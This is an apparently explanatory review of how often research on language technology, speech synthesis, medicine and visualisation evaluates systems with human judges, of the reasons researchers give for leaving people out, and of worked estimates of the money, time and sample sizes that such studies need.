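Research on education technology often does not involve the people the technology is meant to help. In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) read 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education, such as essay scoring and grammar correction. Only 9.8% reported deploying a system to real users, while 79.4% presented systems that never reached them. Most of the rest were surveys or dataset papers, and excluding those would raise the deployment rate only to about 11%.

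Deployment is a demanding standard, and Gaudeau and colleagues say that basic research can reasonably come before it. Their counts of who took part are more revealing:

| Group | Papers that mention the group | Papers that include it in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and students | 170 | 38 (22%) |
| Teachers | 97 | 26 (27%) |
| Domain experts | 88 | 50 (57%) |

Papers that included people often gave them a small role. Learners were mostly test subjects who supplied data, and teachers were mostly annotators or evaluators with no say in the design. Many papers cite teachers' workload as a reason for automation, but some include no evidence from teachers on whether the system would reduce it.

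### Medicine and safety

Medical papers often need expert judges because a program cannot determine whether a clinical note is complete or a treatment plan is sensible. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* covers 19 studies, and in 14 of them (74%) people evaluated a language model's output. For example, clinicians scored notes and patients filled in satisfaction questionnaires.

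Other medical reviews report much lower numbers, but they measure different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies, of which 34% compared a model with ophthalmologists and 24% used real patient data. Neither figure is a rate of human evaluation, because the ophthalmologists did the same task as the model and the patients only supplied records. A study without such a comparison or patient data could still have specialists grade every answer.

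People can also contribute by writing the correct answers beforehand. Of the 40 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, 33 (82.5%) scored models against human labels, and clinicians supplied the labels in 22 of those. A test of whether a model can find a diagnosis in a patient's record may need no other human involvement. The objection to using labels for explanations is weaker here because the task has a correct answer.

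Expert judges are less suitable when the readers are patients. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 studies of language models that provide health information to patients. In 13 of them, a panel of experts, typically two to five, evaluated the text. A few studies had larger groups, including one with 258 patients.

Safety researchers also tend to use people as judges more than as participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how Google asked experts whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts' assessments help to show what the models know. To find out whether the models make would-be attackers more capable, researchers would have to compare people working with and without them.

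Most safety evaluations do not test ordinary use either. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites recent reviews in which most evaluations tested individual responses to prompts researchers had prepared. Few evaluations covered several turns of conversation, and those usually simulated an attack. These evaluations would not detect harms that develop over months of everyday conversations, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes three levels of testing: a system's capabilities, how people interact with it, and its wider effects on society. A safe result at the first level does not guarantee one at the other two.

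### Where human involvement is normal

Human evaluation is the norm in speech synthesis. At Interspeech 2014, a leading speech research conference, 74 papers synthesised speech and evaluated it, and 64 of them (86%) asked people to judge the result. Listeners usually rate short clips from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of text-to-speech systems, still describes listening tests as the primary way to assess how speech sounds. The *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge* (2026) bases 50% of its score on human ratings, 30% on automatic metrics and 20% on an LLM judge.

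One reason text-to-speech papers use listening tests so often is that the automatic alternatives are poor. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, say these tests dominate because there is no single correct answer and there are no automatic metrics. Metrics now exist, but Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, compared 16 and found that only their own had a correlation above 0.50 with listeners' ratings in every case they tested.

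Listening tests are also quick. Chiang and colleagues estimated that a listener could rate 20 short clips in under five minutes, or about 15 seconds each. But speed cannot be the whole explanation, because judging images is about as fast. The median rating in Otani and colleagues' main experiment took 18 seconds. Image researchers also have unreliable metrics, yet almost half of the text-to-image papers used no human judges.

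Speech synthesis differs most clearly from the other fields in what reviewers expect. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers that papers should include a listening test or justify its absence. Their examples of good reasons are that the language has too few speakers for the team to recruit enough listeners, or that a well-established objective measure of the relevant quality exists. In most of the other fields here, authors can leave people out without explaining why. The expectation of a listening test may have lasted partly because no metric was ever good enough to replace listeners, so its own effect on how often papers include one is hard to isolate.

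Some speech researchers break with the custom. *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech with Adapters* (2025) rejects crowdsourced listening tests as "costly, lengthy, and unreliable" and uses only automatic measures on 1,000 utterances. Neither of Cooper and colleagues' examples covers cost or unreliability. One measure uses a speaker-recognition model to check whether the synthetic voice resembles the target speaker, which might qualify as an established objective test of that quality. It is a much weaker test of whether the voice sounds natural.

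The complaint about unreliability has some basis. Of the 80 papers with listening tests that Chiang and colleagues examined, 68 did not report how qualified listeners were selected or invalid answers were handled. Scores also bunch near the top of the scale as synthetic speech improves, which makes good systems hard to tell apart. To address such problems, Cooper and colleagues recommend better tests, for example with screened listeners, harder sentences or direct comparisons between two systems.

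Research on how people use computers also often involves people. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) found that 74.1% of papers at the main visualisation conference in 2024 and 2025 involved human participants. It also cites earlier counts in which about 90% of papers at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, had a study or evaluation. The rate was lower for one technical topic within visualisation, the use of large language models to interact with visualisations. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found that 25 of 48 papers had a user evaluation, with a median of 12 participants.

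### Comparing the counts

The definitions behind the rates below differ too much to rank the fields by how seriously they take people. For example, the same 204 education papers give a rate of 10% for deployment, 13% for including teachers and 19% for including learners. The rates also depend on the method of counting, as the two rows for explainable AI show.

| Field and audit | Years | Papers in the denominator | What counted | Rate |
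|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, Suh and colleagues | About a decade to 2025 | 18,254 from a database search | Human study, if the title or abstract matched the search terms | 0.7% (a floor) |
| Explainable AI, Nauta and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 312 that introduced a method | User study | 22% |
| Text-to-image generation, Otani and colleagues | Mostly 2017–2022 | 37 | Human evaluation | 54% |
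| Image captioning, *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* | From 2010 | About 314 | Human evaluation | 30% |
| Calibrated recommendation, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach | 2011–2025 | 53 | User study; online test | 8%; 2% |
| Educational language technology, Gaudeau and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 204 | Deployment to real users | 9.8% |
| Speech recognition with LLMs in health care, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* | LLM era | 19 | People evaluating LLM outputs | 74% |
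| Speech synthesis, Interspeech papers | 2014 | 74 that evaluated synthetic speech | People judging the speech | 86% |
| Visualisation, *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* | 2024–2025 | All papers at the conference | Any human participants | 74% |

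## What researchers say about their reasons

The most direct evidence of why researchers leave people out of evaluations, which a literature audit can't show, comes from *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* by Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022). They interviewed 18 people who research or build text-generation systems, then turned the themes into a survey, which 61 people completed. About half of the respondents worked only in academia, and most of the rest worked in industry or in both.

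The study predates today's chatbots. Its questions about automatic evaluation concern BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics, so the answers don't show what researchers think of LLM judges.

Zhou and colleagues used snowball sampling, inviting people and groups they knew and asking them to pass the invitation on. People who know evaluation researchers probably care more than average about evaluation. The sample is also small enough that, even if it were random, a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

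### What limits evaluation and what guides it

Respondents ranked the resources that most limited their evaluations and the considerations that most guided them. The table shows the share who put each answer in their top three. Zhou and colleagues split the figures by sector only where the two sectors differed.

| Answer in the top three | All | Academic | Non-academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: relevant datasets | 59% | 48% | 70% |
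| Limit: expert annotators | 50% | | |
| Limit: ability to deploy the system | 42% | | |
| Limit: crowdsourcing costs | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Limit: relevant metrics | 36% | | |
| Guide: existing standards and practices | 55% | 67% | 43% |
| Guide: available datasets and metrics | 36% | 45% | 26% |
| Guide: performance in real use | 29% | 12% | 46% |

A shortage of datasets limits every kind of evaluation, so it doesn't specifically explain why researchers leave people out. The next three limits do concern people. The label "crowdsourcing costs" is narrower than the option respondents saw, which was insufficient access to crowdsourcing "due to cost, availability, time, or any other reason". If respondents had ranked the survey's eight resources at random, each would have landed in the top three 37.5% of the time, so the 37% for crowdsourcing makes access to crowdworkers an average constraint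 in this sample. Access to experts was a bigger constraint.

Existing practice, the most common guide, is an odd reason because it doesn't explain why anyone adopted the practice in the first place. Its popularity is consistent with Schmidtová and colleagues' finding that researchers rarely justified their choice of metric in published papers.

The survey also covered which methods respondents considered reliable for their own system and how often they used each one.

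| Method | Consider it reliable | Always or often use it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard automatic metrics | 50% | 85% |
| Crowdsourcing | 56% | 34% |
| Inspecting outputs themselves | 71% | 77% |
| Evaluation with users of a deployed system | 89% | 30% |

Respondents used automatic metrics most and trusted them least, and the reverse was true of evaluation with real users. The difference in trust between metrics and crowdsourcing is only about four people, which means little. The gap between 89% and 30% is much harder to dismiss, and access to users probably explains a lot of it. Only 12% of academics regularly evaluated with users of a deployed system, compared with 46% of other respondents.

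### Reading outputs without reporting it

In the same survey, 89% of respondents said they always or often used some form of human evaluation, but audits find it in only about half of text-generation papers. Both figures can be right, because the survey included work that isn't reported in papers.

The questionnaire had no question about human evaluation as a whole, so the 89% must combine answers about several methods. Of the respondents, 77% said that they or their teammates always or often examined outputs manually during development. The other methods were crowdsourcing (34%), deployed users (30%) and expert judges (25%). These three could account for the full 89% only if nobody used more than one of them, so the total almost certainly includes people whose only method was reading outputs.

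Only 38% of respondents who read outputs (about 29% of all respondents) always or often followed a formal method, such as a labelling scheme or a rule for choosing which outputs to read. One interviewee described the process as "me reading a lot of samples" and choosing the version that seemed better overall.

Informal reading is a good way to find unexpected errors, but it is poor evidence that one system is better than another, because the reader usually knows which system wrote each text, wants the new one to do better, and doesn't keep count.

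Product teams work in much the same way. In early 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs, at companies from tiny startups to Fortune 500 firms (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they try out the system and judge the results by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts and 13 ran automated tests.

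Some vibe checks were fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, checked whether each result sounded like the character, and scored it out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. A data scientist used first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many more outputs for users to rate.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to systems with unpredictable outputs and no single right answer, and that researchers should support them rather than replace them. This is a good argument for starting with a vibe check, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. One participant called their own approach "not at all scientific".

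For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878 people there. They received 332 responses, including 182 to the part about LLMs. In that part, 76.6% reported that evaluation took manual effort. The response rate was below 3%, so the people who replied may be quite unlike those who didn't, and one company's habits may not be typical.

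Later accounts misreport some of these numbers. Van der Maden and colleagues give 76.6% as the share of teams' effort that goes into manual testing, but it is the share of respondents who reported putting effort into manual testing. They also write that 71% of Zhou and colleagues' respondents trusted manual inspection over automated approaches, but those respondents rated each method separately rather than choosing between them.

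Informal checks are also common outside text generation. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners whose work ranged from chatbots to epidemiology, and 11 made up their own inputs to look for failures. A team at a speech-training company chose a transcription service by sending it their own recordings and looking over the results. Eight of the 18 did no systematic checks of how their model behaved on particular kinds of input, and all eight wanted to do more. One said that nothing was easy enough to set up. The complaint is believable, although Cabrera and colleagues had some interest in hearing it because they were designing a tool for such checks.

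### Metrics decide what people see

When researchers recruit judges, they often show them only the systems that have already done well on automatic metrics. Among Zhou and colleagues' respondents who used crowdsourcing, 47% said their use of it always or often depended on the system first reaching a certain score. One interviewee explained that there were too many possible versions to test, so the team picked the ones with good metric values.

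This saves money but can exclude good systems. Suppose the hospital's developers train 20 versions of the letter tool and send the three with the highest word overlap to doctors. Word overlap can rank a sentence with a tenfold overdose above a correct paraphrase, as in the warfarin example, so a version that paraphrases well might finish among the bottom 17, and no doctor would read its summaries. An auditor would still count the paper as having human evaluation, but the doctors' ratings would only compare the three versions fairly, not show that the best of the 20 was among them. The team also wouldn't discover the problem with the metric, because nobody rated the versions it eliminated.

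Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy for *More than Marketing?* and found that benchmarks played a similar role. A low benchmark score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high one did not guarantee deployment. This is a sensible way to use a test that is easy to run, if the score is roughly right and a more serious test follows.

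### Barriers to studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked more directly what keeps researchers from working with people. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They studied human research, which is broader than human evaluation because it includes any collection of new data from people, such as interviews and fieldwork. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The second column gives the ratings of the 32 respondents whose main area was technical.

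| Barrier | All | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference not to do such research | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Poor fit with their methods | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
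| Ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Respondents rated practical barriers well above doubts about the value of the work. In every discipline, they valued human research more than they practised it. Technical researchers were less enthusiastic about it than those who study AI in its social setting. They were also less sure how to do it, rating uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for the other group. One interviewee said "we try very hard to avoid humans", but had found that some questions could not be answered without them.

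Most invitations went to people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, and nobody was paid to respond. Researchers who think human studies are pointless had little reason to fill in a survey about them, so the ratings probably understate how common that view is. Bo and colleagues also asked about barriers in general, but neither they nor Zhou and colleagues asked authors why a particular paper had no human evaluation, which would be the most useful question.

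### From reasons to testable claims

The reasons researchers give are not always their actual reasons. Lack of time is easier to admit than a dislike of dealing with participants, and someone who follows the custom of their field may never have had a reason. It therefore helps to restate the reasons as claims that others can check without relying on self-reports.

In the surveys and interviews, researchers give five reasons for not using human evaluation: people cost too much, their judgements are unreliable, automatic judges are good enough, the right experts or users are unavailable, and the work does not help get a paper published. Researchers often combine these reasons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives three in one sentence, calling LLM evaluation a feasible alternative "given the cost and subjectivity of human evaluation" and adding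 that its results generally agree with those of experts on some tasks.

### People cost too much

Bo and colleagues' respondents rated time and funding as the two biggest barriers, and one of the product practitioners complained that "humans don't scale". Part of the problem is that human judges have to start over each time a team changes its model or prompt, whereas a program can recompute a metric overnight. One interviewee in the same study thought that companies update some models too often for people to evaluate every version.

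Whether human evaluation costs too much depends on what researchers could do instead. Another interviewee said a colleague who ran large studies with people wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months of work on one would give a good result. The colleague could evidently afford the studies but saw a better use for the time.

Someone could test the claim by comparing the cost of a human evaluation large enough to support a paper's conclusion with the rest of the project's budget. If the evaluation cost only a few per cent of that budget, money would be a poor explanation for leaving it out. The comparison should include the researchers' own hours, since time ranked above funding among the reasons researchers gave.

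### Human judgements are unreliable

Researchers seem more willing to admit faults in human judgement than in automatic metrics. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorted the limitations that researchers list in their own language-technology papers. Subjective or inconsistent human annotation came up in 840 papers (5.2%) and reliance on automatic metrics in 564 (3.5%), although metrics are the more common method of evaluation. The comparison is rough because the first group includes complaints about dataset labels, which are unrelated to judging outputs.

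A newer worry is that the judgement may not be human. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 100 of whom had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they thought an LLM had written. Most inferred this from the style of the text or how quickly it arrived, though nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Forty-one of the 44 had expected the problem, but ten of these took no precautions, and five of those ten did not know what to do.

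The real rate could be higher than 44%, because careful prompting makes LLM text hard to spot. It could also be lower, because some people naturally write like an LLM and because researchers with a bad experience were more likely to take part. The survey was about written answers, and a crowdworker who only clicks on a rating leaves no text to inspect. Surveys of researchers have the same weakness, since nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this one.

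The test of reliability is whether the same system wins when an evaluation is repeated with new judges. Disagreement between individual judges does not by itself show that the method is unreliable, because they may be noticing different things. A practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about test sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the user's request, which delighted the user but looked like a bug to the engineers.

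### Automatic judges are good enough

Microsoft's developers had mixed views of LLM judges. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 50.6% of respondents had tried them, and nearly all of those (47.3% of respondents) found them at least somewhat useful. Yet 65.6% reported that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable, so some respondents held both views. The two are compatible if developers use the LLM for a first pass. Some teams did this and had people review its verdicts, because it could be "flaky" and judge similar responses differently. Others relied on LLMs too much, asking them whether generated code had correct syntax, which an ordinary program can check with certainty.

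Only three of the 19 participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study actively used LLM judges, and one had rejected them as a "black box". The contrast with Microsoft may reflect a difference in resources, since Microsoft has built internal tools for LLM judging.

Whether a benchmark is adequate also depends on the decision it informs. Hardy and colleagues found that academics generally considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, while people in product and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. A score can show that a new method beats an old one on a shared task without helping a nurse decide whether to rely on the system.

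This claim is the most straightforward of the five to test. Some papers already report the test, a comparison with human ratings, but agreement with the human judges proves little unless they are competent.

### The right people are out of reach

Half of Zhou and colleagues' respondents listed expert annotators among their top three limits. 87% thought that experts always or often contribute something that standard crowdsourcing cannot, but only 25% regularly sought them out. *SPHERE* (2025) found a similar shortage in published work. Of 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations, three recruited domain experts, and the rest used crowdworkers or students or did not describe their participants.

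Some of the difficulty of involving people is real. In interviews with Bo and colleagues, researchers working on health said they had trouble reaching medical specialists and patients. One researcher, who needed people with very specific qualifications, had to recruit several times after scammers answered the advertisement. Researchers outside universities may also lack an ethics board to approve a study. A manager at a non-profit got around this by funding fellowships for students, whose universities could provide the oversight.

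Privacy rules can prevent even a company with millions of users from reading what its system tells them. Microsoft's developers cannot read commercial customers' conversations, so they have to infer quality from indirect signals such as thumbs-up clicks. This is a good reason not to read outputs, and more money or effort would not remove the restriction.

In other cases a partnership is enough. *SPHERE* gives the example of a team that built a training system for mental health counsellors and recruited participants through 7 Cups of Tea, an existing online support service. Testing the access claim would mean recording how many teams tried to recruit suitable people, how long it took and how many failed. It would also mean checking whether people who are easier to recruit, such as students, reach the same verdicts as the experts, since access matters much less where they do.

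### Publication does not reward the work

In 2026 Reiter blamed the research culture for "quick and dirty" evaluations, arguing that they are a rational choice because many researchers feel pressure to publish a lot of papers and reviewers often show little interest in whether an evaluation is valid or carefully run. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) makes the same argument about error analysis, in which researchers examine a system's mistakes by hand. The analysis takes effort and limited page space, so authors will understandably skip it if papers get accepted without it.

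These are experienced researchers' opinions, not measurements, and Bo and colleagues' survey appears to contradict them. Respondents rated the effect on publication at 1.0 and the effect on their careers at 0.93, near the bottom of the list. But lack of time, at the top of the list, may be partly the same complaint, and the survey cannot separate the two. In a field that rewards the number of papers, researchers who lack time for a human study are likely to be using that time for another paper.

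Averages also obscure the severe pressure that some researchers face. One doctoral student, whose adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to slip in the work that mattered while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theory group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would see them as women's research and take her less seriously.

Product teams don't need to publish, but they too can find that evaluation brings little reward. Seventeen of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. One team tested a chatbot on a user who found it patronising. The team believed her but did not know whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. Another participant asked what the company would do if an automatic score for groundedness (how closely answers follow the source documents)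 came out at 0.5, and nobody would say. Automatic scores have this problem too, so it helps explain why companies neglect evaluation in general, but not why they would prefer automatic evaluation to human evaluation.

If reviewers' demands lead researchers to use human evaluation, it should be more common where reviewers insist on it, as it is in speech synthesis, and should increase when a conference changes its rules. COLING 2018, a language-technology conference, explicitly asked reviewers about error analysis and gave an award for the best one. Comparing its papers with those from earlier and later years would be an easy test. The ACL's 2022 checklist offers weaker support, since reporting improved only modestly when it was introduced, but it asked authors to disclose what they had done and did not require them to involve people in their evaluations.

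## What a human study costs in money, time and approvals

Researchers rate lack of time and lack of funding as the biggest barriers to working with people. For human evaluation, a short formula gives a fair estimate of both:

cost = items × judgements per item × (minutes per judgement ÷ 60) × hourly pay + platform fees + piloting + training + analysis

Judges' total pay grows in proportion to the size of the study. Most of the other expenses and work depend on how unfamiliar the task is. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, recommend small pilots when nobody yet knows how people will use a system. They also had to build a working interface for each of the five tasks they studied. A team that only wants ratings of finished texts can mostly avoid that work.

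### A budget for one comparison

Suppose the hospital's developers want to know which of two versions of the letter tool writes better summaries. They choose 200 letters, and three people compare the two summaries of each letter.

Two minutes per comparison is a reasonable guess, and at that rate 600 judgements take 20 hours. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of AI answers to clinical questions. The median comparison took 127 seconds, even though the physicians rated each pair on five qualities. Long letters would take longer, and the cost would rise in proportion.

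A reasonable budget for crowdworkers is $15 an hour, though many have earned far less. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites estimates that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, earned about $3 an hour, well below the US minimum wage.

Physicians' pay varies widely. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a medical benchmark for use in Japan, budgeted about 860,000 yen for 80 hours of physicians' work, or 10,750 yen an hour (about $70 at 150 yen to the dollar). *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

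| Cost | Crowdworkers at $15 an hour | Physicians at $70 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging (20 hours) | $300 | $1,400 |
| Pilot and training (5 hours) | $75 | $350 |
| Platform fee (a third of pay) | $125 | none |
| Researchers' time (40 hours at $50) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $2,500 | $3,750 |

The pilot hours, the platform fee and the researchers' time are guesses, but changing them wouldn't affect the overall result much. With crowdworkers, the researchers' time makes up 80% of the total cost. It would still make up two thirds if the researchers needed only 20 hours to write the instructions, set up the task and analyse the results. Using physicians at $500 an hour instead of crowdworkers would raise the total to $14,500.

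An LLM judge is much cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Suppose each comparison takes 3,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, and the developers run each pair twice, swapping the order in case the model favours the first summary. The 400 runs would cost about $26. Hisada and colleagues paid similar amounts, $28.70 for a secondary LLM grader and $60 for all their use of paid models.

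The crowdworkers and their platform would cost $500, about 20 times the $26 for the LLM judge. But someone also has to write the LLM judge's instructions and check its verdicts against people's. If that took the same 40 hours, the first comparison would cost $2,500 with crowdworkers, only about 23% more than the $2,026 with the LLM judge.

The gap grows when the developers repeat the comparison. Testing 19 new versions against the current one would cost about $490 with the LLM judge, $7,600 with crowdworkers and $26,600 with physicians, even with no further piloting or set-up. Model prices are also falling. A single comparison with the LLM judge would have cost $32 at the previous version's prices. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives those prices as $10 and $50 per million tokens.

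### How many comparisons are enough

The 200 letters in this budget were an arbitrary choice. The number the developers need depends on how small a difference they want to detect. If people really prefer the new version's summaries 60% of the time, a small sample could easily show a tie or even a preference for the old version.

By convention, researchers use a test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and they want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That chance is the study's power. If the true share who prefer the better system is p, the number of independent comparisons they need is roughly:

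n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, in a test for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The table applies the formula with one two-minute judgement per item. It covers only the judging, done by crowdworkers who cost $20 an hour including the platform fee.

| True preference | Comparisons needed | Crowdworkers | Physicians at $70 an hour | Physicians at $500 an hour |
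|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | $31 | $110 | $783 |
| 60:40 | 194 | $129 | $453 | $3,233 |
| 55:45 | 783 | $522 | $1,827 | $13,050 |
| 52.5:47.5 | 3,138 | $2,092 | $7,322 | $52,300 |

If raters' preferences between two systems are half as far from an even split, detecting the difference costs roughly four times as much. Human evaluation is therefore more expensive when two good systems are close in quality than when one is clearly better.

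Ties increase the number of comparisons a study needs because the formula counts only those in which the judge had a preference. When the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, they preferred Gemini 28.5% of the time and Claude 26.4%, and called the other 45% ties. At that rate, a team would need about 350 comparisons to get 194 preferences. Excluding ties, the physicians' preferences split 52:48, and reliably detecting a true difference that small would take nearly 10,000 comparisons.

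OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool in the same study, beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy by 45.0% to 14.7%. Around 30 preferences would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

The median human evaluation in the language-technology papers that Mei and colleagues coded covered 170 items. With one independent comparison per item and no ties, a study this size has a 75% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference but only a 25% chance of detecting a 55:45 one. A null result is therefore very weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

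### Why three judgements are worth less than three

Having three people judge each item triples the pay but does not triple the evidence. If one summary contains an obvious overdose, all three doctors will choose the other, and the second and third verdicts add almost nothing. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per item and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same item. A ρ of 0 means that these are no more alike than judgements of different items, and a ρ of 1 means that they are always identical. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

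Feng and colleagues report a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of their five qualities. This form of kappa is close to ρ, the correlation between judgements of the same item. With ρ = 0.3 and three judgements per item, the design effect is 1.6, so the 600 judgements in the hospital's budget give about as much precision as 375 independent ones. Treating all 600 as independent would make the reported error margin about a fifth too small.

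If the only question is which system people prefer, judging more items once each is usually a better use of money. To match 194 independent comparisons, a team using three judges per item would need about 311 judgements, which takes 60% more paid time. Researchers still need several judges on some items to measure agreement. Majority votes also make sense when each verdict matters by itself, such as whether a particular summary is safe to send.

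The more closely judges agree, the less an extra judge adds. Researchers often present high agreement as a strength of their study, and it is, but it's also a reason to spend any extra money on new items rather than more judges.

For a study of the median size, 170 items, collecting three judgements per item instead of one would raise the chance of detecting a 55:45 preference from 25% to about 43%. This assumes many different people do the judging. More often, two or three annotators judge everything, and because each person has consistent tastes, their judgements are correlated across items as well as within them.

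Suppose three annotators each judge all 200 pairs, and one of them slightly favours short summaries. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is even 0.05, the resulting design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 600 judgements then provide about as much evidence of what people in general prefer as 55 independent ones. Thirty people judging 20 pairs each would cost the same in judging pay and provide as much evidence as about 300 independent judgements, but the team would have to recruit and train ten times as many people. Using three annotators is fine if only their opinions matter, but papers usually make broader claims.

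### Ways to spend less

Many teams save money by asking people to judge only part of the test set. *Better than Random* (Ruan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,404 language-technology papers and found that 270 (19%) had done this. About 39% of the 270 did not explain how they chose the subset, which lets authors pick one that favours their system.

Even a truly random subset can give misleading results. Ruan and colleagues drew five random samples from each of 16 datasets that people had already judged in full. In 87.5% of the datasets, the ranking of the systems changed from sample to sample. The datasets had an average of about nine systems, and a swap between two nearly equal systems counts as a change, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is.

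One remedy is to choose the items for human judging more carefully. A program uses automatic metrics to predict the quality of the outputs for each item, then picks items from across the range of predicted quality, avoiding near-duplicates. As human scores arrive, it updates its predictions and picks the next batch. This method found the best system in 93% of cases with no additional judging.

The choice of format can also save money. *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* (Morrison, Tang and colleagues, 2022) suggests starting with ratings from 1 to 5, which cover many systems cheaply, and then running pairwise comparisons only where the ratings leave the winner unclear. Pairwise comparisons can detect subtle differences with far fewer participants than ratings. For teams that combine human and LLM ratings, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many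 of each they need.

### What expert studies have cost

Budgets are hard to find, partly because most papers do not report pay. Published budgets often combine judging outputs with preparing test data. Hisada and colleagues' 80 hours of physicians' time covered writing and reviewing 80 test cases as well as grading, or about one hour per case. They kept the hours down by having a language model draft the Japanese version of each scoring criterion, and specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

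*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a much larger payment of $48,700 to 38 experts, or about $1,280 each, for annotating and cleaning the test data. That sum excludes the work of 18 experts who judged outputs from 13 models and checked an LLM judge.

Pay may not be the main obstacle, even when the evaluators are doctors. At the median speed, Feng and colleagues' 1,156 comparisons would take about 41 hours and cost less than $3,000 at $70 an hour. The 149 physicians each made about eight comparisons, which is roughly a quarter of an hour of work. The hard part was reaching that many physicians in the right specialties.

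OpenEvidence, the company whose tool won, sent the survey invitations under a plan it had agreed with the researchers. About half of the physicians who took part had accounts with the company. The researchers hid which system wrote each answer. They also analysed users and non-users separately, and found that the tool's lead was smaller among non-users. A company with a commercial interest can make recruitment much easier, but its involvement may also bias the results.

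### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has people judge every new system on difficult work. Mazeika and colleagues built it from freelance projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours and were worth an average of $633 each. Commissioning the work again would have been very expensive, so they mostly bought existing samples from the freelancers who had done it, at an average of $41 each.

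Judging work is much quicker than doing it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether an AI deliverable was acceptable. With 240 projects and three evaluators per project, testing one agent takes about 137 hours of evaluator time. A full pairwise comparison of two agents, at 17.4 minutes per judgement, would take about 209 hours.

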